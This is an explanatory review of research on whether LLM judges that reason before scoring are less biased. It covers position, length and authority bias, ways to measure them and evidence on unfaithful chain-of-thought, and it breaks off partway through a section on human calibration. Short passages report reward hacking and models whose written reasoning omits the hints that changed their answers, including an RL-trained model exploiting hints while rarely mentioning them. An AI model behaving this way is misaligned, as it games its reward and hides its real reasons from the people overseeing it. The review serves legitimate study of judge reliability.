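# Whether reasoning before scoring makes LLM judges less biased

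## What is a judge that reasons before scoring, and how is its bias measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank models on benchmarks, to filter generated text and to supply the reward when training a new model. The practice spread because the alternatives were poor. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE compare a text with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues noted in *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) that these metrics often miss coherence and creativity. Human graders notice both but are slow and expensive.

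*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared LLM judges with human experts on open-ended questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, slightly above the 81% on which the experts agreed with one another. The 85% figure excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When both are included, GPT-4's agreement with the experts falls to 66%, and the experts' agreement with one another falls to 63%.

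Judges work in two main formats. In pairwise judging, the model picks the better of two answers to a question. In pointwise judging, it scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging catches smaller differences, but the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of models being tested. Li and colleagues describe how an answer with a score of 5 can lose a pairwise comparison to an answer with a score of 4, and how a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

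When a judge's verdict serves as the reward in training, the judge is also a reward model, and its biases do more damage. A benchmark judge that favors long answers ranks some models too high but doesn't change their answers. In reinforcement learning, each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model drifts towards any cue the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting flaws in the judge rather than by doing the task better. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may pass very long wrong answers as correct, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines reasoning judges used as reward models.

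### Three ways to get a verdict

A direct judge gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. The simplest example is the scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no text. A chat model is also a direct judge if its prompt asks for the scores before the explanation, as a widely used prompt from early 2023 did. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explanation written after the score cannot have contributed to it, because a language model writes from left to right.

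Their remedy was to ask for the explanation first. This is a prompted chain of thought, and it turns the same model into a reasoning judge, meaning one that writes out reasoning before its verdict. On 80 questions, the change raised agreement with the majority of three human annotators from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. (These are gains in accuracy. Whether the verdicts also became less biased is a separate matter.)

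A direct judge draws its verdict $y$ from $p(y \mid x, a, b)$, where $x$ is the question and $a$ and $b$ are the answers. A reasoning judge first draws a text $t$, the reasoning trace, from $p(t \mid x, a, b)$ and then draws the verdict from $p(y \mid x, a, b, t)$. Some recent models have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the trace on or off without changing the weights, so an experiment can use the same model as both a direct judge and a reasoning judge.

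Developers can also train a judge to write its reasoning trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in two stages in *RM-R1*. The first was distillation, in which the judge learned to imitate reasoning that a stronger model had written to justify the known right choice. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the judge wrote its own trace and earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it did not. The prompt included instructions to write a grading rubric for chat questions and to use solve-first grading for maths and code, which means working out an answer before grading the candidates' answers.

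In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained their judge by reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic pairs. To reduce order effects, they showed the judge each pair in both orders and gave it part of the reward only if it picked the right answer both times. The reward in both projects depended only on the verdict, not on the quality of the reasoning.

### What counts as a bias

The word "bias" often covers any bad verdict, which makes it useless for asking whether reasoning helps. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, draw a sharper line. Let $Q(I, R_i)$ be the quality of answer $R_i$ at the task in instruction $I$. An ideal verdict depends on nothing else:

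$$J = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\})$$

A real verdict may also depend on irrelevant attributes $Z_i$ of the answers, such as tone, and on the surrounding context $C$:

$$J = f(\{Q(I, R_i)\}, \{Z_i\}, C)$$

A judge has a judgment bias if its verdicts shift systematically when $Z$ or $C$ changes while quality stays fixed. It makes a judgment error if it gets $Q$ itself wrong through lack of knowledge or skill. For example, a judge that accepts an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36", has failed at arithmetic and was not misled by an irrelevant cue. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for counting such failures as bias.

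A judge that reasons before scoring may well become more accurate because it makes fewer arithmetic mistakes, yet still favor long or confident answers as much as before.

The table lists the main biases, with examples adapted from Zhou and colleagues and from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In each example, the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. Assistant A correctly answers 0.9, and Assistant B answers 0.11.

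| Bias | Irrelevant cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Where an answer stands in the prompt | The judge picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first |
| Length bias (verbosity bias) | Extra words without extra content | B wins after someone pads it with talk of a careful examination |
| Distraction bias | An unrelated sentence | A note that B loves pasta changes the verdict |
| Bandwagon bias | A claimed majority | "90% of people believe B is better" tips the verdict to B |
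| Authority bias | A claimed expert or a citation | B wins after gaining a reference to an invented textbook |
| Superficial reflection bias | A phrase that imitates deliberation | "Wait, let me think about it" stands between the answers, and the judge picks the later one |

A bias can run in either direction. In tests by Wang and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

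It is also not always clear whether a judge is responding to an answer's quality or to a superficial cue. A longer answer, for example, may score higher because it contains more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by testing judges on answers padded with filler and on answers with real content cut off. All five models reliably preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. Some rewarded padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 penalized it. Invented citations are harder to classify, because a judge that distrusts an answer whose source looks fake may be reacting to a real defect.

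### From position bias to reasoning judges

Early studies found large effects. In May 2023, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. When they swapped the order of the answers, ChatGPT's verdict changed on 66 of 80 questions, although they had instructed it to ignore order. GPT-4's verdict changed on 37. In June, Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test with pairs of nearly identical answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap in 65.0% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did in 23.8%. They also padded 23 answers by restating their lists in other words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. That autumn, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) covered more kinds of bias, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large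 Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than humans did.

Judges trained to reason arrived in August 2024, when Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to write a chain of thought before ruling on a solution. When such a verifier chose among several candidate solutions to grade-school maths problems, the share solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. More reasoning judges followed in 2025. *J1*, *RM-R1* and *Reward Reasoning Model* all appeared in May, and *CAMEL* (2026) describes two others from that year: EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan and carries it out before the verdict, and Think-J, which learns from data on thinking traces. The aim was mostly accuracy, though J1's consistency reward targeted position bias, and the prompt in *Reward Reasoning Model* instructs the judge not to be swayed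 by order or length.

Researchers tested general reasoning models for bias at about the same time. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, April 2025) compared models such as DeepSeek-R1 with related non-reasoning models and named superficial reflection bias. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve biases.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) found much less position bias in five LLM judges from 2026 than in older ones. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 of the newer judges' verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Emotional tone swayed the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. The evidence on length is mixed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong preference for verbose answers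 in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, but all five 2026 judges in the October study marked down a better answer when it was padded.

### Adding a cue and judging again

A judge's ordinary verdicts are not enough to show that it is biased. If it keeps choosing the longer answer, the longer answers may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* argues that comparison data alone can never separate quality from a preference for a certain presentation style, so an experimenter needs trusted labels or control over how the answers are presented.

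Ye and colleagues supply that control in a procedure they call CALM, which Lukassen and colleagues still followed in October 2026. It runs as follows:

1. The judge receives the original prompt and gives a verdict $y$.
2. The experimenters add one irrelevant cue. For padding or a fake citation, a language model edits one of the answers. For a claimed majority, a fixed sentence goes into the instruction.
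3. The judge receives the altered prompt and gives a verdict $\hat{y}$.
4. If the cue was truly irrelevant, $\hat{y}$ should equal $y$.

This measure of bias is valid only if the better answer is still better after the edit. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a second model re-examine the edited pairs and discarded those where the better answer no longer looked better. For length bias, they kept 291 of 500 pairs.

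Three numbers summarise the outcome over $N$ pairs, with $y^*$ as the correct verdict:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Accuracy after injection} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places or a cue appears. Ye and colleagues call this the robustness rate, and use "consistency rate" for the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the same prompt twice.

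Plain repetition, without a cue, shows how often an LLM judge changes its verdict by chance. If a judge keeps 88 of 100 verdicts after a cue but only 91 of 100 on plain repetition, the cue accounts for about 3 of the 12 changes. Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the "excess", and using it can reverse a ranking. They compared LLM judges with typed decision models, which are direct judges that return a probability for each answer and write no text. The typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by the raw robustness rate, but in only three by the excess.

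### Why accuracy and consistency are both needed

In a hypothetical test, three judges each see ten pairs of answers in both orders, which gives twenty verdicts per judge. Judge A treats 0.11 as larger than 0.9 because 11 is larger than 9, and all ten questions depend on this comparison. Judge B picks the better answer in both orders on six easy pairs, but always picks the first answer shown on the other four, which are close. Judge C gets eight pairs right in both orders and two pairs wrong in both.

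| Judge | Right, better answer first | Right, better answer second | Accuracy over both orders | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 60% |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 100% |

Judge A is perfectly consistent but always wrong. It has no position bias, so a study that reported only consistency would rank it above B. Reporting only accuracy would not distinguish B from C, even though all of B's mistakes come from order, and anyone who controls the order can choose the winner in four of the ten contests.

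Something like Judge A occurs in practice. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but their agreement reflected a pattern common to the models rather than the humans' view.

For position bias, a stricter score called position-consistent accuracy combines the two measures. Whitehouse and colleagues use it on two of their benchmarks, counting a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Judge B gets 60% on this measure, Judge C gets 80%, and a coin flip would get 25%. Benchmarking studies sometimes run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This keeps position bias from deciding the winner but doesn't make the judge less biased. Pointwise judges score one answer at a time, so they have no position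 bias, but padding and citations can still change their scores.

These figures depend on the test pairs. GPT-4 changed 37 of 80 verdicts when Vicuna-13B faced ChatGPT, but only 4 of 80 when it faced the weaker Alpaca-13B, because a wide gap in quality outweighs the cue. Averages can also hide a bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found no significant overall preference for the first answer in GPT-4.1-mini, although 24 of 29 questions showed significant position effects when analysed individually.

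Zhou and colleagues use another measure, the bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong after the cue. It excludes pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, which keeps most judgment errors out of the count. However, it can miss a bias toward the second answer, because their position test begins with the better answer in first place and then moves it to second. Judge B would score 40%, but a judge with the opposite habit, always choosing the second answer on close pairs, would score zero because all its failures occur in the original round. This is a problem for studying reasoning judges, since Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models tend to favour later positions.

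The measured bias also depends on which answer carries the cue. In the October 2026 tests, a fake citation on the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.81, while the same kind of citation on the better answer lowered it to 0.41. The models marked down the answer with the citation in both cases, so a test that put citations only on worse answers would have counted this bias as good judgment.

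## Why might reasoning reduce a judge's bias, and why might it fail to?

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, credits expanded reasoning with significant improvements in both fairness and accuracy. This view could be right or wrong for several reasons, which predict different results.

### How reasoning could help

The simplest reason reasoning might reduce bias is that it gives the judge more evidence about quality. Before deciding, the judge can redo a calculation or list what each answer leaves out, which would reduce the influence of irrelevant cues. If this is what happens, accuracy and consistency should rise together. The gains should be largest on questions where there is something to check, such as maths and code, and small on questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better.

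Reasoning could also make the judge apply the criteria it was given. Many prompts tell the judge to grade for accuracy and relevance and to ignore length, but a judge that scores without reasoning has no place to work through these criteria. If so, reasoning should reduce the biases that the criteria rule out and leave the others unchanged.

Finally, the judge might notice a cue and discount it, for example by writing that a claimed majority is no evidence that an answer is correct. This can only work on cues that look suspicious, such as a sentence about what 90% of people believe or, perhaps, a reference to an invented textbook. The order of the answers doesn't look suspicious, because the judge sees only one order and can't tell from the prompt that it would have decided differently in the other. If reasoning works this way, it should reduce bandwagon bias more than position bias.

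### How it could fail

The judge may have mostly settled on a verdict by the time it finishes reading the answers, in which case its reasoning trace only justifies a first impression. A reasoning judge would then have the same biases as one that scores without reasoning, and cutting or editing its trace would have little effect on the verdict.

Reasoning can also increase the influence of an irrelevant cue. Once the judge has written that Assistant B cites a textbook, that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to reach a verdict, and its next sentence may build on it. If this happens, the judge should lean further towards the response with the cue as the trace goes on.

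An answer can meet a judge's criteria superficially. To a judge checking whether an answer is thorough and well supported, padding looks like thoroughness and a fake citation looks like support. Length bias and authority bias would then get worse because the judge was following its instructions, even while position bias improved. Reasoning may therefore reduce some biases and increase others.

### A model of sensitivity and push

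A small model helps to keep these possibilities apart. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let $d$ be the quality advantage of answer A over answer B, let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity to quality, and let $b$ be a push towards whichever answer stands first. The log-odds of choosing A are

$$\ell_1 = sd + b \quad \text{(A first)}, \qquad \ell_2 = sd - b \quad \text{(A second)}$$

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B. Zero means even odds, and a positive number means the judge leans towards A.

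Suppose a direct judge has $s = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, and A is better than B by $d = 1$. The log-odds are 1.3 when A comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, so the judge's preference changes with the order. If reasoning raises $s$ to 2, the log-odds become 2.8 and 1.2. The judge now prefers A in both orders and does better on a consistency test, even though $b$ is still 0.8. On a closer pair, with $d = 0.2$, the reasoning judge's log-odds are 1.2 and −0.4, so its verdict still changes with the order.

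In general, order determines the verdict whenever the quality gap is smaller than $b/s$. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 2 lowers that threshold from 1.6 to 0.4, but order still determines the verdict for smaller gaps. The table also covers the other mechanisms. Each cell gives the log-odds with A first and then with A second, and "flips" means that the more probable verdict changes when the order is swapped.

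| Effect of reasoning | $s$ | $b$ | Clear gap ($d = 1$) | Small gap ($d = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct judge) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3, −0.3: flips | 0.9, −0.7: flips |
| Judge becomes more sensitive to quality | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8, 1.2: stable | 1.2, −0.4: flips |
| Judge discounts the cue | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55, 0.45: stable | 0.15, 0.05: stable |
| Cue gets more room | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1, −1.1: flips | 1.7, −1.5: flips |
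| Judge becomes twice as confident about everything | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6, −0.6: flips | 1.8, −1.4: flips |

The judge that discounts the cue is the least biased of the five, but it is not a very good judge. On the small gap it picks A only 51% to 54% of the time, so its sampled verdicts would often change by chance. A raw robustness rate would make it look bad, and Lukassen and colleagues' "excess" measure is meant to solve this problem.

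The last row describes a judge that becomes more confident without gaining any information about the answers. Doubling both $s$ and $b$ leaves $b/s$ unchanged, so the same pairs flip. If the judge samples its verdicts, it becomes slightly less consistent on those pairs. With a clear gap, the direct judge picks the same answer in both orders about 46% of the time, compared with about 37% for the judge with doubled values.

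A judge with higher $s$ and the same $b$ flips less often, but whether it is less biased is debatable. Someone ranking models on a benchmark may not care why the flips went away. The reason matters more when the judge supplies the reward in training, because it then often compares answers from the same model. Those answers may be close in quality, and $b$ still decides the verdict on close pairs.

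Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use nearly the same model and show how to tell the two changes apart. In their version the log-odds in the two orders are $2\theta + 2\beta$ and $2\theta - 2\beta$, where $\theta$ is the preference between the answers and $\beta$ is the position bias. Adding the two cancels the bias, and subtracting them cancels the preference. In the notation used here:

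$$sd = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}$$

For the clear pair, this gives a preference of 0.5 and a push of 0.8 for the direct judge, and a preference of 2 and the same push for the more sensitive judge. With log-odds from both orders, an experimenter can therefore tell whether reasoning weakened the push or merely outweighed it, which a count of flips cannot show. Log-odds from only one order cannot separate preference from push. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated comparisons, and it estimated a position bias of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for one that favoured the first answer.

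Judges usually return a label and not a probability, so the estimate requires many swapped pairs. Swapping also recovers only the product $sd$, so the experimenter has to hold the pairs fixed or have trusted labels to tell a more sensitive judge from a set of easier pairs.

Swapping the order of the answers also fails to detect length bias. Suppose the push goes to the longer answer in either position, and the longer answer, A, is slightly worse, with $d = -0.2$. With $s = 2$ and a push of 0.8, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.4 in both orders, so the judge consistently favors the worse answer. Here too, a higher $s$ (above 4) would outweigh the push, but only a test that changes the length can reveal the bias.

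### Close pairs and easy pairs

The model implies that position bias should be worst when the two answers are about equally good. Wang and colleagues had already found evidence of this in 2023. The order of the answers strongly affected GPT-4's verdicts when its scores for them differed by at most one point, but the verdicts were relatively stable when the scores differed by three or more.

The largest test is *Judging the Judges* by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different paper from the 2026 one with the same main title. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 LLM judges on 22 tasks, mostly by pairing each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On both benchmarks, every judge was clearly more consistent when the quality gap between the answers was larger, while prompt length had hardly any effect.

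Their way of measuring the gap makes this result look stronger than it is, though. They had no outside measure of quality and used the judges' own verdicts. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders, $l$ the share that it loses in both, and count everything else as a tie, including the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself. The gap is then the distance of the model's win rate from one half:

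$$\delta_q = \left| w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w - l) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| = \frac{|w - l|}{2}$$

Since $w + l$ can't exceed the share of consistent verdicts, $\delta_q$ can't exceed half of that share. A gap of 0.4, for example, is possible only if at least 80% of the verdicts are consistent. Part of the link between gap and consistency is therefore arithmetic. The 2023 score gaps have a milder version of the same problem, because they too come from the judge. The whole effect is probably not an artefact, since GPT-4 rarely changed its verdict when Vicuna-13B faced the weaker Alpaca-13B, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

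In the model, a judge's bias is the same on every task, which is too simple. In the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but clearly preferred the later answer on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Reasoning could therefore remove a judge's position bias on one kind of task but not on another.

If the model is roughly right, any comparison of reasoning and direct judges will depend heavily on the choice of test pairs. In the example, reasoning changes the outcome only for pairs with a gap between 0.4 and 1.6. Verdicts on wider gaps were already stable without reasoning, and verdicts on narrower gaps still flip with it. On MT-Bench, over 80% of the judges agreed with one another on more than half of the pairs, so many of its pairs are probably too easy to show any benefit. A benchmark of near-ties could also hide the benefit.

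### More confidence in both directions

Some evidence supports the table row in which the judge becomes more confident about everything. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, ran three open models of 32 billion parameters with thinking mode on and off. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend, or will default on a credit card payment; they did not judge answers. Each description of a person came in two versions that differed only in sex or race. A pair counted as a flip if its two versions got different predictions.

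| | Same prediction with thinking | Flip with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Same prediction without thinking** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| **Flip without thinking** | 620 | 68 |

Thinking removed 620 of the 688 existing flips (90%) but created 3,508 new ones among the 40,716 pairs that had agreed. The overall flip rate went from 1.7% to 8.6%, and it rose for every model on every dataset. Two more models from other families showed a similar pattern when prompted to reason.

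Pan and colleagues then examined how the flips arose. They cut each trace into ten equal parts, fed the model the first part, then the first two, and so on, and made it answer each time. In pairs where thinking created a flip, the probability of a yes differed between the two versions by an average of 0.024 without thinking and 0.835 at the end of the trace. Typically the model kept its initial prediction for one version and drifted to the opposite prediction for the other. In pairs where thinking removed a flip, the average gap shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. They conclude that thinking amplifies confidence, and that whether this creates or removes a bias depends on what has accumulated in the trace.

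This is good evidence that a trace can turn a tiny difference into a firm disagreement, but weaker evidence that thinking makes models more prejudiced. Without thinking, the models answered "no" 83% of the time, and on the reoffending question one of them answered "no" to both versions in 4,981 of 5,000 pairs. A model that answers "no" for nearly everyone will rarely treat two people differently. As the authors point out, when most pairs start with matching answers, almost any change in the answers will create more flips than it removes.

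Of the 3,508 new flips, 1,638 gave the "yes" to the male or white version and 1,870 to the female or non-white version. This near-even split looks more like instability than a systematic shift, and any small change in wording can alter the rest of a trace. One exception was QwQ-32B, which showed a clear bias when it predicted reoffending. In that task, 269 of its new flips went against the non-white version and only 82 against the white one.

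The best evidence on confidence in actual judges comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They recorded the probability that a judge assigned to each possible verdict, with and without a chain of thought. The spread of those probabilities was always narrower with the chain of thought. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without when it scored single answers, and 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without when it chose between two answers.

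Some of this narrowing follows from the method, because each figure describes the verdict after only one trace. With a different trace, the judge might have been just as sure of the opposite verdict, and the figures don't capture that variation. Near-certainty at the end of a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether the judge would decide the same way again.

The position-bias results from the same experiments are more telling. GPT-4o chose between pairs of answers in both orders, and the authors measured how far its preference moved when the order changed:

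| GPT-4o on RewardBench | With chain of thought | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Average squared shift | 0.083 | 0.037 |

The average shift is the same with and without reasoning, so by this measure reasoning did not reduce position bias. With reasoning, however, the average squared shift is more than twice as large and nearly equals the average shift. For numbers between 0 and 1, this can happen only if almost every shift is close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o with a chain of thought therefore hardly changed its preference on most pairs and reversed it completely on about 8 in 100. Without a chain of thought, the same total was spread over more and smaller shifts. Small shifts are easier to correct, because averaging the two orders leaves a slight preference that is often right. They are no better for someone who reads only the final verdict, since a move from 55% to 45%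 also reverses it.

Chain of thought didn't reliably make these judges more sensitive to quality either. When each score was the average of the judge's score distribution, judges were more accurate without chain of thought in 30 of 40 comparisons. But it helped small models choose between two answers. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench.

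Reasoning can also reduce bias while making a judge less accurate. When GPT-4o ranked several MT-Bench answers at once, making it compare them in pairs first reduced the correlation between position and rank from 0.056 to 0.041, but lowered accuracy from 86.8% to 83.7%. That doesn't fit the idea that reasoning helps by extracting more evidence, although writing out pairwise preferences is a limited form of reasoning.

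### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

The arguments for reasoning so far assume that the trace affects the verdict. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that traces are often unfaithful. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

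That work predates models trained to reason. In 2025 Chen and colleagues (a different team from *RM-R1*'s) repeated the exercise with two such models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. In a related experiment, a model trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

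Young extended the test to 12 open models, each of which answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on size. They also depended on how acknowledgement was classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text, but in 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who audits a judge by reading only its closing explanation may therefore miss a cue that is mentioned openly in its trace.

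The high rates are not altogether reassuring. Every case in the count is one where the model changed its answer because of the hint. A model that acknowledges the hint in nine out of ten of these cases noticed the cue and followed it anyway, so noticing is not enough for discounting. (The count leaves out cases where the model noticed a hint and rejected it, so it can't show how often noticing does help.)

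A trace that omits a cue may still have shaped the answer, because the cue may have steered the reasoning without appearing in it. To test this, researchers have to change the trace. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes how Lanham and colleagues did so in 2023, by cutting traces short and inserting errors, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. According to Young, the influence of the trace varied a lot from task to task. The drift that Pan and colleagues observed suggests that the trace did affect the answer, at least for their predictions, because the model's answer changed as it received more of the trace.

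Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks, even in thinking models, though less often. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. Similarly, a judge with position bias can explain why the first answer is better and then, after the answers are swapped, explain why the other one is, with each explanation plausible enough that it may read well on its own.

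In most tests, judges' explanations have not mentioned the cue that influenced their scores. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges favoured answers labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled 1950, and answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by an LLM, but their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise concludes that judges often decide for reasons missing from their explanations.

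*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that judges of summaries also changed their explanations to fit irrelevant labels. Requiring the judges to give proof before stating a preference made both their rankings and their explanations much steadier. This is some evidence that what a judge writes first can influence its verdict, although the instruction itself may have had an effect, regardless of what the judge wrote.

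## Does writing out reasons make human judges more accurate?

Psychologists have found mixed results when testing whether writing out reasons improves judgment. In some experiments, people who wrote down their reasons made worse choices than people who didn't. In others, writing down reasons made people less biased or less overconfident. If the conditions that determine whether writing reasons helps people also apply to LLM judges, we can use them to predict when reasoning before scoring should help.

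### Jam, posters and faces

The best-known evidence against giving reasons comes from Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, which compared 49 college students' preferences among brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course both agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither. Analysing reasons seems to have drawn attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute seems to have made the courses look more alike. The finding about evaluating every attribute is a concern for LLM judges such as RM-R1 that work through a rubric.

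It isn't obvious that students should agree with experts about jam, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the test. They showed 43 female undergraduates five posters (a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break"). One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other answered questions about their studies and career plans. Everyone then took a poster home. Of the 21 who gave no reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who gave reasons. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they had hung the poster and how much they liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, averaging −0.26 on a standardised index, compared with 0.26 for the others.

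Wilson and colleagues think that giving reasons changes how much weight people put on each attribute. Suppose a person's liking for poster $j$ is a weighted sum of its attributes:

$$L_j = \sum_k w_k x_{jk}$$

When people look for reasons, the weights $w_k$ shift towards qualities that are easy to put into words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Monet scores 8 on qualities that are hard to describe and 4 on those that are easy to describe, while the cat scores 3 and 7. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the Monet wins by 6.8 to 4.2. With the weights swapped, the cat wins by 5.8 to 5.2. The written reasons fit this account. People listed about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), and the attitude expressed in their reasons correlated 0.93 with their later ratings.

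An LLM judge can more easily mention length, headings and citations in a reasoning trace than explain what makes one poem better than another. If LLM judges behave like the students, reasoning could strengthen length and authority bias, particularly on questions of taste.

The effect has limits, since people can probably explain quite well why they like something such as a can opener, as Wilson and colleagues point out. In their data, giving reasons lowered later satisfaction mostly among students who had taken few art courses, from 0.21 to −0.54, compared with a drop from 0.14 to −0.02 among the rest. However, with so few participants, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

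Describing a face in words also seems to make it harder to recognize, an effect known as verbal overshadowing. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber in writing were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who listed US states and capitals. Many psychologists doubted the size of the effect. *Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014) describes a replication across 31 laboratories, in which the drop was only 4 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

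However, the first round got the timing wrong. Participants described the robber right after the video and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, whereas in the original experiment, which found a 25-point drop, the description came just before the lineup. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the test with the original timing, the drop was 16 points (12.1 to 20.5), and every laboratory found a drop. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, suggests that describing a face may lead people to look at it feature by feature and to keep doing so at the lineup. The two rounds can't confirm this, because they differed in both the wait before the description and the wait after it. If the wait after the description caused the difference, LLM judges that reason before scoring resemble the condition with the larger drop, because they give their verdict right after writing their reasons.

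It's also unclear whether describing the robber damaged anyone's memory. In the replications, most of the extra errors came from people saying the robber was not in the lineup rather than picking the wrong man, so describing him may only have made them more reluctant to choose. The robber was present in every lineup, so the experiments can't separate worse recognition from greater caution, and counting an LLM judge's flips has a similar weakness.

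### Contrary reasons

The evidence in favour of reasons mostly concerns one kind of reason. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, studied overconfidence on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. People are well calibrated if they are right on 70% of the answers to which they give a 70% chance, and so on for every level of confidence. If $n_t$ answers get confidence $p_t$ and a share $c_t$ of them is correct, the calibration error over $N$ answers is

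$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (p_t - c_t)^2$$

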